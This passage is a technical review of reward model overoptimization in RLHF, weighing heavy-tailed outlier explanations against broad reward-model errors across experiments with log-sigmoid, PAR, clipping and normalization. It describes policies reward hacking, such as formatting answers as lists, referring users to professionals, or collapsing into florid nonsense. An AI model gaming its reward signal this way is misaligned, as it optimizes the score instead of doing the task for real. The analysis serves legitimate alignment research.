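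A language model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, they could still cause the same problems as heavy-tailed scores if they get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed distribution closely enough over the range they cover.

For both sets of Starling scores, they drew a histogram and three diagnostic plots. For the Pythia scores, they drew only a histogram and a normal probability plot. A normal probability plot sets the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution, and normal scores fall on a straight line. An exponential plot does the same for the upper half of the scores. A light tail keeps its slope from growing without limit, and the curve bends downwards if the tail is lighter than exponential. The third plot shows the Hill estimator, which averages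 how far the largest scores lie above a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. With the scores in descending order, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, it is

H(k) = (1/k) Σ log(s_i / s_(k+1)), for i = 1 to k.

If the chance of a score above s falls as s^(−p), the estimate should settle near 1/p across a range of k. If the tails are light, the estimate does not settle at a positive value.

One problem with using the Hill estimator on reward scores is that it uses ratios, which depend on the zero point. A score of 6 with a cutoff of 3 contributes log 2, or 0.69. Adding 10 to every score, including the cutoff, reduces that to 0.21, although the reward model's predicted choices stay the same. The estimate's value is therefore hard to interpret, and whether the plot levels off as the cutoff changes is more informative.

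| Reward model | Sequences scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling, 7B | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Ambiguous |
| Starling, 7B | 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens | Approximately normal, with a longer tail of low scores |

In the ambiguous case, the scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the exponential plot contained one outlier that fitted either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the plot, which would correspond to a power law with p = 5, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama sequences because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. They conclude that the reward models are consistent with light-tailed error.

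Sampling reveals little about responses that are very rare relative to the sample size. A sample of 16,000 has an 85 percent chance of missing a type of response that occurs once in 100,000. So the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own output, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average proxy reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

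This is decent evidence against the kind of outlier that would make catastrophic Goodhart possible, at least for these two models. It is weaker evidence about actual RLHF. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the space of sequences. The Llama sequences also began with five random tokens, whereas RLHF compares responses to a real prompt. Kwa and colleagues did not train a policy against Starling and then examine the scores of its responses.

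### The lack of newer measurements

Both reward models are now old, and no comparable published measurement of reward models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) comes closest, observing that widely used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for. The researchers had to construct heavy-tailed rewards artificially for their experiments.

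In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report both light and heavy tails, but they call a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. That is almost the opposite of a few responses scoring far above the rest. They scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and applied a version of the Hill estimator to the distance between each score and 1. Under the definition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, every distribution between 0 and 1 is light-tailed. Their results do show that the shape of the upper tail varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, which may not be visible in a single pooled histogram.

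Extreme scores might still be a useful warning sign even if they are not heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested a similar idea on 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. They tried to predict where best-of-n would give more correct answers if it chose from fewer responses. The spread of the top scores didn't help, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.355 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.59), where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was a much better predictor, with an area of 0.972. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so this can't show that their size is harmless in reinforcement learning. It does show that a wide spread of scores is a poor guide to whether the reward model misranks the responses it scores highest.

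### How light-tailed error can still cause a decline

Kwa and colleagues note that their results do not explain why Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers gold reward. This should not happen if the reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. A policy trained towards high-error responses may be activating features that the reward model scores highly but people do not like, such as excessive length. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had heavier tails than open ones.

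A footnote in their paper gives an example of dependent error. Quality V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise it is zero. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality. Yet almost every response with a proxy reward above some high threshold, such as 10, is a mediocre one with a large error. The chance of V being above 10 is about 10^(−23), while a mediocre response with V = 1 needs an error above 9, which has a probability of about 3 in a million.

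By calculation, average quality approaches 1 as the threshold rises, not the base average of 0, which is the value given in the footnote. The error therefore limits the gain to 1 but does not eliminate it. Among the mediocre responses, one with V = 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than one with V = −1. It is about 180 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, so the selected responses concentrate near the top of the interval.

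If the noisy responses are instead those with V between −1 and 0, the example produces the result the footnote describes. Average quality is 0 under the base policy, rises to 0.64 among responses that score above 2, falls to −0.33 among those that score above 4, and approaches 0 again as the threshold rises further. These scores are not very rare, since about 1 response in 16 scores above 2 and about 1 in 200 scores above 4.

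With a ceiling of 2 in this example, all responses that score above 2 get the same reward, so the optimal policy's average quality approaches 0.64 as the penalty weakens. The ceiling prevents the decline completely, even though the example has no heavy tail and no outliers. The reward model misorders responses near the top because its noisiest scores go to responses of below-average quality. An experimenter who saw only that the ceiling worked could easily conclude that outliers had caused the problem.

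Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for normal error whose variance depends on quality. As best-of-n draws more responses, the quality of the winner approaches whichever level has the largest error variance. If that level is below average, selecting the highest-scoring response eventually does worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, this happened even when the proxy ranked responses fairly accurately, with an accuracy of 0.828 in one failing case. The mechanism is plausible for real reward models, because their errors may vary most on strange, bad responses unlike anything in their training data, but the proof does not establish that they do.

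### Penalizing large scores in reward model training

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct empirical case for blaming abnormal scores. A reward model computes its score by multiplying a weight vector by its final hidden state, the vector that represents the prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls when the gap between the preferred and rejected scores widens. The length of the weight vector stays close to 1 during training, so training widens the gap mainly by changing the hidden states. Hong and colleagues propose that overoptimization comes mainly from the lengths, or norms, of these hidden states becoming too dispersed.

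They call a reward model overoptimized when it keeps improving on data like its training set but stagnates or gets worse on new prompts and new kinds of responses. This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to the decline in gold reward during policy training, although an overfitted reward model could well mislead a policy later.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

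λ [(1/(2|B|)) Σ r(x, y)]²,

where the sum covers both responses in each of the |B| pairs in a training batch, and λ sets the strength. Hong and colleagues describe it as penalizing outliers and give a gradient that is proportional to each response's own score. The formula as printed has a different gradient. It squares the average score, so a 10 and a −10 cancel out and incur no penalty, and when the average is positive it pushes every score down equally, whether the score is 1 or 10. The gradient they state belongs to the average of the squared scores, which would indeed shrink large scores the most. The difference affects what the experiments can support, since the printed penalty fixes the zero point of a batch and does little to extreme scores as such.

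In their first experiment, Hong and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as the gold standard and had it label 51,200 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these pairs and measured how well each one ranked responses from unfamiliar language models to unfamiliar prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The penalty raised τ from 0.587 to 0.611 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and from 0.609 to 0.631 for a Llama model of similar size, but only from 0.5566 to 0.5573 for a smaller Qwen model. A loss designed to widen the gaps even further did worse than the standard one, as their hypothesis predicts. Dividing out the size of the scores entirely did worse still, which fits the hypothesis less well.

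They then trained a policy against the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. In the second half of training, the gold reward levelled off but did not decline with the standard reward model, and kept rising with the regularized one. The comparison is by training time, not at equal KL divergence, so the difference could come from better selection or from a different speed of training.

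Results at a larger scale were mixed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 percent but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70 percent. Hong and colleagues consider the hard pairs more important, citing evidence that accuracy on them best predicts a trained policy's performance. To train a policy, they used a reward model with a milder penalty. They tested the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as a judge and corrects for length. Its win rate was 9.02 percent, compared with 8.41 percent for a policy trained with the standard reward model, and its responses were about 40 percent shorter, with an average length of 1,337 instead of 2,180.

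That drop in length looks more like the result of correcting a broad error than of removing a few extreme scores. The penalty also changes how the reward model ranks responses, which no strictly monotone transformation of its final scores can do. Better ranking could explain the improvement even if extreme scores were never a problem.

Every batch has a highest score, so a high score within a batch is not necessarily an outlier in the heavy-tailed sense. The largest of 256 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and one cannot tell from a single batch how fast the tail falls beyond that. Wide dispersion does not imply a heavy tail either, since tripling every score makes the variance nine times as large but cannot make a light tail heavy. Hong and colleagues did not test for heavy tails, and the hidden-state norms they plot for the larger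 Qwen model range only from roughly 174 to 186.

Responses can be outliers without having extreme scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a method that detects reward hacking by measuring the share of the trained policy's responses whose internal representations in the reward model lie far outside the distribution of those from before RLHF. It treats a larger share as a sign of more severe hacking. A policy that turned every answer into an odd kind of list could have a very large share of such outliers while all its scores stayed within the usual range.

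## Controlled experiment: log-sigmoid rewards compared at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues also tested LSC, the log-sigmoid of the centered score. They trained policies on raw and transformed scores and compared the policies at similar KL divergence, so weaker training alone can't explain any improvement from the transformed reward. The 2024 experiments used small models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current ones.

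### Models, data and judges

The training data came from two Anthropic collections of conversations between people and an assistant, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In each comparison, an annotator chose the better of two responses to the last turn. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on half of each collection and kept the other half for reinforcement learning.

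Each reward model was a T5-base network with 220 million parameters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same helpfulness data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and measured an average accuracy of 66.7 percent on held-out pairs. The policy was PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model, after supervised finetuning on the preferred helpfulness responses. Wang and colleagues trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence. For each reward, they used several penalty weights, chosen so that the raw and LSC policies would end at similar KL divergences.

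For helpfulness, the reference score in LSC was the estimated 85th percentile of base-policy scores for the same prompt. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of those scores. They assumed a normal distribution, which puts the 85th percentile about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. The reward therefore starts to level off at a score that the base policy already reaches in about one in seven samples. For harmlessness, a response counts as good once it scores higher than a refusal such as "I can't answer that".

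Neither of the two judges was used in training. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A response counted as a helpfulness win if its T5-XXL score was above the 85th percentile of base-policy responses, and as a harmlessness win if it was above the 95th. The other judge was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared each response with a random one from the base policy. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the winner.

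T5-XXL is the less independent judge. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that its errors may resemble those of smaller reward models trained on the same data, and they detected more reward hacking with a PaLM 2 judge than with T5-XXL.

### Better win rates, but only with both parts of LSC

At every level of KL divergence, policies trained with LSC had higher win rates than policies trained on raw scores, on both tasks and with both judges. The paper shows the size of the advantage only in plots. The ranking of the two methods stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the percentile that a response had to beat.

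They then tried the two parts of LSC separately on the helpfulness task. Centering alone gave the same results as raw scores, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. This suggests that LSC's advantage does not come from the lower variance of policy updates that centering can bring.

The log-sigmoid alone, with a reference of 0 for every prompt, did worse than raw scores. This is also expected, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. In a later comparison, Fu and colleagues also found that sigmoid-like rewards worked better with centering.

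This failure is some evidence against the outlier explanation. The uncentered log-sigmoid has an upper bound of 0, so it gives a response that scores 1,000 almost no more reward than one that scores 8. If a few enormous scores had caused most of the damage, capping them should have helped. It may have helped, but by too little to make up for the loss of useful differences between ordinary responses. A high ceiling on the centered score, such as min(r − r_ref, 5), would have been a better test because it leaves ordinary scores unchanged, but the ablation did not include one.

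### Fewer very high and very low scores

Wang and colleagues compared raw-score and LSC policies with roughly equal KL divergence, about 18 nats for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. They sampled responses to the same prompts, scored them with the T5-base reward model, and subtracted the median score of base-policy responses. The LSC policies produced fewer very high and very low scores. The pattern was the same at other KL values.

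Wang and colleagues interpret the missing high scores as reduced reward hacking. That fits the outlier explanation, but LSC would have this effect even if every high score were deserved. At a given KL divergence, the optimal policy for raw scores has the highest possible average proxy score, so any other policy must have a lower average. LSC gives almost no extra reward for scores far above the reference, so giving those up reduces the transformed reward least. We can see from the histograms that LSC changed the policy as intended, but not whether the high-scoring responses were bad.

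In an appendix, Wang and colleagues sorted the same policies' responses into 20 equally wide bands of proxy score and plotted the quartiles of the T5-XXL scores in each band. LSC reduced overoptimization most clearly in the high bands. This is evidence against errors of equal size across the whole range, but it fits both the outlier and top-ranking explanations.

The plot is less helpful for choosing between those two. It leaves out every band with 10 or fewer responses, so it cannot show what happens to a few extreme scores. Within one band the proxy scores are nearly equal, so if the judge rates one policy's responses lower there, the size of the scores can't be the reason. The policies must be reaching the same score with different kinds of responses, or on different prompts.

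### Fewer lists and referrals to professionals

Wang and colleagues also counted how often responses used two shortcuts, which are features that raise the reward model's score without making a response better. For helpfulness, the shortcut was formatting the answer as a list. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found this shortcut with the same data and policy model. Lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After RLHF, they made up roughly half of the responses from policies trained against three of the five reward models, and from a policy trained against the average of all five.

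For harmlessness, the shortcut was telling the user to consult a professional. As KL divergence grew, the raw-score policy began to give similar answers to different questions. Wang and colleagues ran a topic model on its responses at about 14 nats and found that the dominant theme was advice that "you should talk to" someone in a given profession. They took seven words from that topic, including "therapist", "doctor", "lawyer" and "police", and counted the responses that contained any of them.

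Raw-score policies used both shortcuts heavily, and LSC policies used them much less. The counts may make LSC look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers found both shortcuts by looking at policies trained on raw scores. LSC policies could use other shortcuts that nobody counted.

These results fit the broad-error explanation much better than the outlier explanation. The base policy already produces lists often, so a policy can learn to turn half its answers into lists without any extreme scores. Separately trained reward models also agree, which suggests a shared preference rather than a few extreme scores in one network.

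But a uniform bonus for lists should persist under LSC. In the earlier toy case with such a bonus, two policies with equal KL divergence had the same share of lists, whatever the transformation. The real decline must therefore have another cause, and differences between prompts could explain it. Suppose that a list adds 0.3 to any score, and that LSC uses a third of the raw-score penalty weight, within the range Wang and colleagues needed to match KL divergence. On the scale of the raw-score objective, the incentive to add a list becomes 0.78 for a response 2 points below the reference, 0.42 at the reference, and 0.09 for a response 2 points above it.

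So LSC would strengthen the pressure toward lists on poor answers and weaken it on good ones. Once most answers beat the reference, adding lists to them earns the policy little extra reward. LSC reduces the reward for real improvements of the same size just as much, but large real improvements are mostly available on poor answers, whereas a policy can add a list almost anywhere. If this account is right, lists should have declined mainly on prompts that the policy already answered well.

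### The gain from improving poorly answered prompts

The decline in very low scores suggests a reason for LSC's success that is unrelated to errors in the reward model. Training on raw scores keeps improving answers that are already good while leaving some prompts with poor answers, a problem Wang and colleagues call underfitting. LSC focuses training on improving the poor answers instead.

This can raise the win rate even if the reward model is perfect. The earlier example, with centered scores of −2 and 0 on one prompt and 3 and 5 on another, shows this if we now assume that all the scores are correct. The base policy chooses each response half the time. The table compares a policy trained on raw scores at β = 2 with an LSC policy at β of about 0.95, so that both have an average KL divergence of 0.11 nats.

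| | Raw scores | LSC |
|---|---|---|
| Better response chosen, first prompt | 73% | 82% |
| Better response chosen, second prompt | 73% | 51% |
| Average score | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average chance of beating the reference | 69.0% | 70.2% |

LSC has the lower average score and the higher win rate. Much like LSC, a win rate gives little extra credit for a large lead, because an easy win counts the same as a narrow one. T5-XXL's criterion for helpfulness also used the same percentile as the LSC reference. Changing the percentile, as Wang and colleagues did, does not remove this bias, since every version still ignores margins. An average judge score at equal KL divergence would show how much of LSC's advantage depends on counting wins.

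*InfAlign* (2024) also shows that the best transformation depends on how success is measured. It trains policies with PPO on a reward based on where a response ranks among base-policy responses. Both this reward and its logarithm are optimal for the standard win rate, but neither is optimal when the best of four responses from each policy are compared.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with combined rewards also suggest that LSC helps even without overoptimization. They added the LSC rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the sum with the best weighted sum of raw scores. LSC did better even at low KL divergence, where they say there was little reward hacking. They attribute this to LSC favouring responses that balance the two properties. For example, a response with a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each property has the same total raw score as one with chances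 of 45 and 99 percent, but LSC favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 at β = 1.

At high KL divergence, the raw-score policies got worse and LSC's lead became much larger, so preventing overoptimization probably explains part of LSC's success in that setting, but not all of it.

### A mixed result at equal penalty weight

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ran the closest later test in *Preference learning made easy*, although they matched penalty weights instead of KL divergence. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on the Anthropic data and on OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations. A separate oracle model relabelled the preferences and later judged the trained policies, so its judgments defined the gold standard.

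The experiment compared raw scores with the sigmoid and log-sigmoid of the centered score, among other rewards. The reference for centering was the score of one newly sampled base-policy response, not an estimated 85th percentile. The table gives percentage win rates over the base policy when the scores came from a learned Bradley-Terry reward model.

| Data and reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
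|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, raw | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Anthropic, sigmoid | 65.7 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 51.7 |
| Anthropic, log-sigmoid | 35.4 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 49.5 |
| OpenAssistant, raw | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant, sigmoid | 62.0 | 52.0 | 54.3 | 50.4 |
| OpenAssistant, log-sigmoid | 63.1 | 62.8 | 60.9 | 54.6 |

On the Anthropic data, policies trained with the log-sigmoid lost to the base policy at every weight. The sigmoid flattens high scores in nearly the same way and did about as well as raw scores, so flattening high scores is unlikely to be the problem. My best guess is that low scores are the problem, because the log-sigmoid has no lower bound and one terrible response can produce a very large negative reward.

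 A noisy reference makes this worse, since an unusually good reference response drags an ordinary answer far below zero.

Noise from the reference also appeared when Zhang and Ranganath tested centering alone. On the Anthropic data, subtracting the score of a sampled response lowered the win rate from 70.5 to 51.8 percent at the smallest weight and from 63.9 to 54.6 percent at the second smallest. In the other six settings, the change ranged from −2.2 to +6.4 points. Wang and colleagues avoided this noise for helpfulness by predicting one fixed reference per prompt, which may be why centering did not hurt performance in their ablation.

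Zhang and Ranganath found that lower training loss went with a higher win rate across all their runs, while the choice of reward made no consistent difference. They conclude that successful optimization matters more than which policy the reward aims at. Their results show that LSC does not always have an advantage, but they don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because Zhang and Ranganath used a different reference and did not match KL divergence.

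Zhang and Ranganath also trained policies directly on the oracle's preferences, which left no reward model errors to exploit. Rewarding the probability of a win, which lies between 0 and 1, still beat rewarding its unbounded log-odds in seven of eight comparisons. At β = 0.01, the win rate was 66.4 percent with the probability and 55.1 percent with the log-odds on the Anthropic data, and 66.7 and 44.3 percent on OpenAssistant. A bounded reward can therefore do better than an unbounded one even when there is no overoptimization. Very large rewards may have made PPO unstable, because they had multiplied the log-odds by five to sharpen the oracle's preferences.

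### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Researchers would learn more from judged quality by score band if they measured it separately for each prompt, with a judge that had not learned from the same preference data. *Whether or Where?* applies a version of this to best-of-n by estimating true quality at each rank of the proxy score. This needs labelled outcomes but gives the same answer under any strictly increasing transformation. If outliers cause the overoptimization, quality should rise with rank and drop only among the few highest-ranked responses. If the reward model misorders good responses in general, quality should level off or fall across a wide upper range. If it gives lists a broad bonus, lists should have lower quality than other responses with the same score in every band.

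A simpler check would be to remove the highest-scoring 1 percent of responses from both policies and judge the rest. If the raw-score policy still trails by nearly as much, extreme scores can't account for the difference. The rival explanation predicts that most of LSC's extra wins come from the prompts the base policy answers worst. Splitting the prompts by how well the base policy answers them would test this.

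The point at which quality starts to decline gives some evidence about which responses the reward model misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed proxies in a toy model with five possible outputs. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that are rare at first, and the other overrates the most common output. The largest error is 0.9 in both cases. True reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and later falls to 0.40 when the errors are on the rare outputs, but it falls from the start when the error is on the common output. The late decline of Wang and colleagues' raw-score policies in the combined task therefore suggests errors on responses that were uncommon at first, but such responses need not have extreme scores.

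## Controlled experiment: clipping, normalization and sigmoid rewards in PPO

The LSC experiments did not include ordinary clipping or normalization, so we can't tell from them whether a simpler change would have worked as well. Fu and colleagues ran PAR, LSC, clipping and two normalizations in the same PPO setup. The policy they trained on raw scores collapsed almost completely, so they could see which transformations prevented a collapse.

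### Models, data and settings

The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned it for two epochs (passes through the data) on the preferred responses in a preference dataset, and used the resulting "SFT model" as the base policy. They trained a reward model from the same network, and it agreed with about 70 percent of held-out preferences. They then ran PPO for one epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The two datasets were UltraFeedback-Binarized, with about 33,000 comparisons after filtering, and a subset of Anthropic's helpfulness data, with about 43,000. Most of the published detail concerns UltraFeedback.

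They tuned the training settings so that proxy reward would grow continuously, which made overoptimization likely. They also subtracted a length penalty from every score before transforming it, at 0.01 points for each token beyond 300. A 400-token answer loses a full point under raw scores. Under PAR, the same penalty lowers the reward of an answer with a centered score of 4 by only about 0.03, because the sigmoid shrinks all differences between scores that high.

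Ten times per epoch, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's on 256 test prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. It also compared the policies with the SFT model on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, where a policy unchanged from the SFT model would score 50 percent.

Clip clips scores at running limits. Meanstd normalizes them by their running mean and standard deviation, and Minmax by their running minimum and maximum. Three other baselines change the reward model instead of its scores. WARM averages the weights of five reward models that Fu and colleagues trained with different learning rates. ODIN adds a second output to absorb the effect of length, and policy training ignores that output. Reg adds a small multiple of the squared scores to the reward model's training loss.

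### Collapse after one epoch, but equal peaks

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent, and the average length of responses after one epoch.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint | Length after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1 | 70.5 | 2,008 |
| Clip | 0.0 | 70.6 | 3,096 |
| Meanstd | 0.03 | 69.9 | 3,183 |
| LSC | 47.6 | 72.2 | 1,556 |
| Minmax | 67.0 | 69.0 | 1,159 |
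| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 | 1,207 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 70.0 | 1,073 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 69.0 | 3,672 |
| Reg | 0.0 | 69.4 | 1,868 |

After one epoch, five of the nine policies lost to the SFT model almost every time, while PAR won about 71 percent of its comparisons.

The differences between methods nearly disappear at their best checkpoints. For each method, Fu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their own test prompts, then evaluated it on AlpacaEval. The results range from 69.0 to 72.2 percent, each with a sampling error of about 1.6 points on 805 instructions. PAR's final checkpoint scored higher than its selected one, which also suggests that the results are noisy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not raise peak performance.

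So PAR postpones the collapse, and a developer who stopped raw-score training at the right moment would have had an equally good model. PAR is still useful, because finding that moment requires a judge more reliable than the reward model. But the policy trained with PAR shows no sign of reaching a higher peak than the raw-score policy. If PAR had removed a major source of error, it should have, because training could have continued to improve the policy after the raw-score policy began to decline.

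The raw-score policy's win rate of 0.1 percent means that nearly all of its responses were worse than the SFT model's. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it replied with florid nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The outlier explanation is consistent with this if such responses were rare at first and training made them typical, but it also requires that their scores were extreme.

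The failure of Reg counts against that view. Reg penalizes squared scores, which shrinks large scores the most, as Hong and colleagues intended their sum-to-zero penalty to do. Yet the policy trained against the Reg reward model collapsed as badly as the raw-score policy. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.005, so a stronger penalty might have helped.

### Fixed ceilings and the reward threshold

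Fu and colleagues tested their claim that rewards should be bounded by training with fixed ceilings on the reward, including min(r, 5). Lowering the ceiling raised the win rate and lowered the proxy reward. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had the same effects.

The ceiling had to be low to work well in this experiment, whereas the outlier explanation predicts that its level should matter little. Fu and colleagues observed that the policies trained with raw scores, Meanstd, Clip and LSC all began to get worse when their average proxy reward reached about 6. A ceiling of 5 is below that average, so it caps the rewards of typical responses as well as exceptional ones.

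They found a similar limit after converting scores into preference scores, the reward model's own estimate of the chance that a response beats a reference response. Preference scores agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's win rates until the preference scores passed about 0.8, when the win rate suddenly fell. For a single response, a preference score of 0.8 means a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference. An average of 0.8 over many responses requires a somewhat larger average lead if the leads vary a lot, but not an extreme one.

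These thresholds fit the top-ranking explanation better than the outlier explanation. Under the top-ranking explanation, the reward model's scores track quality until a response scores moderately above the reference, and beyond that a higher score does not mean a better response. The thresholds also fit a broad error that training amplifies until it outweighs the real improvement. Quality began to fall at about the same average proxy reward with Clip as with raw scores. If isolated high scores had been driving the raw-score policy, capping each one at one standard deviation above the mean should have let the average rise further before quality fell.

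The idea of a reward threshold is older than PAR. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards composed of several simpler ones. For each component, they looked for the value beyond which more proxy reward meant worse responses, which they called a proxy point. They found that these points depend heavily on how the components correlate. A threshold measured for one component alone may therefore be wrong when training optimizes several together.

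Their remedy adjusts each component's weight during training. The policy has to reach a threshold for each reward while staying close to the base policy, and the weights are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. A reward's weight rises while its average is below the threshold and falls when it is above. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model. It locates the proxy point by running PPO without a KL penalty and plotting the proxy reward against a gold model's scores.

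Such a constraint limits the average score, while PAR limits each response's reward. PAR therefore doesn't need a measured threshold, but where it levels off depends on the reward model's scale. If the scores were ten times as large, the sigmoid would level off after a tenth of the improvement.

### Why Clip failed

Clip should have been an effective defence against isolated extreme scores. Yet the Clip policy's win rate after one epoch was zero.

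The likely reason is that Clip's limits move with the policy. When the running mean reaches 6 and the standard deviation is 1, the upper limit is 7, so Clip does not cap an average score of 6. All the responses can therefore drift together toward the region where the reward model is unreliable. How quickly the limits move depends on how far back the running mean and standard deviation go.

This makes Clip's failure fairly strong evidence that the collapse did not require isolated extreme scores within a batch. However, a large enough outlier can widen Clip's limits so much that they fail to contain the next outlier. If 999 responses score 2 and one scores 1,000, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation 31.5, so the upper limit is about 34.5. This objection holds only if the reward model produced scores of that size, and the result for Minmax suggests that it did not.

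### Why Minmax worked for a while

Minmax only shifts and rescales the scores as long as its running values stay fixed. If outliers caused the collapse, minmax should have done little to prevent it, but the minmax run reached 67 percent after one epoch and showed no decline during it.

A stronger effective KL penalty can explain this, since dividing the scores has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight. Meanstd divides by the standard deviation, while Minmax divides by the whole range, which is about eight standard deviations for 33,000 normally distributed scores. With an illustrative standard deviation of 1.5, a coefficient of 0.005 becomes equivalent to 0.0075 under Meanstd and about 0.06 under Minmax. The Minmax value is close to the 0.1 that also improved results with raw scores. Minmax's range can also only grow, so the effective penalty increases when the policy reaches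 new high scores.

A stronger KL penalty under Minmax would explain why Minmax succeeded and Meanstd collapsed, even though both are linear and neither treats outliers specially. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the reported results do not include a comparison at equal KL divergence. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs, the Minmax policy got worse, as one would expect if the stronger penalty had slowed overoptimization without preventing it.

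Minmax learned about as well as the other methods, so scores hundreds of times larger than ordinary ones probably didn't occur in that run. A very high score stretches the range, which shrinks all the other differences and makes the policy more cautious. A score of 1,000 early in training would have raised the effective penalty weight to about 5 and kept the policy almost exactly where it was. Scores two or three times larger than ordinary ones could have occurred without stopping Minmax from learning, so someone defending the outlier explanation could still argue that the added caution helped it.

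### The slope of the sigmoid

PAR also kept its win rate through a second epoch, so a fixed increase in the penalty may not explain all of its success. Its bound on KL divergence cannot explain the result either, because a one-epoch run with a low learning rate is unlikely to get near the 200 nats that the bound permits.

The slope of the sigmoid matters much earlier. For responses with similar scores, PAR acts like raw training with a penalty weight of 0.005 divided by the slope at that score. The slope shrinks as the policy improves, so the equivalent penalty grows:

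| Centered score | Slope | Equivalent penalty weight for raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

Early in training, when responses score about as well as the reference, the policy can improve fairly freely. Once its responses score 4 points above the reference, the equivalent penalty is 14 times as strong. PAR therefore works somewhat like early stopping, except that it stops separately for each prompt and nobody has to choose when.

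PPO's usual normalization of advantages does not undo this. An advantage is the amount by which a response did better than the critic predicted, and PPO often rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, as Fu and colleagues did. The rescaling restores the overall size of PAR's small rewards, but it enlarges the KL penalty by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. It also does not restore the difference in weight between prompts with poor answers and prompts with good ones.

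Fu and colleagues' SgFc function provides the best evidence that slope matters more than the existence of a bound. Like PAR, SgFc is a bounded function of the centered score, but it rises slowly at first and then faster. The policy trained with it improved more slowly than PAR's and later showed reward hacking. This contradicts the simplest version of the outlier explanation, in which almost any bound would prevent hacking. It is also hard to reconcile with an account based only on keeping rewards small. An outlier explanation could still be correct if SgFc gave much more reward to the undeserved scores than to ordinary good ones, because its bound took effect at too high a score.

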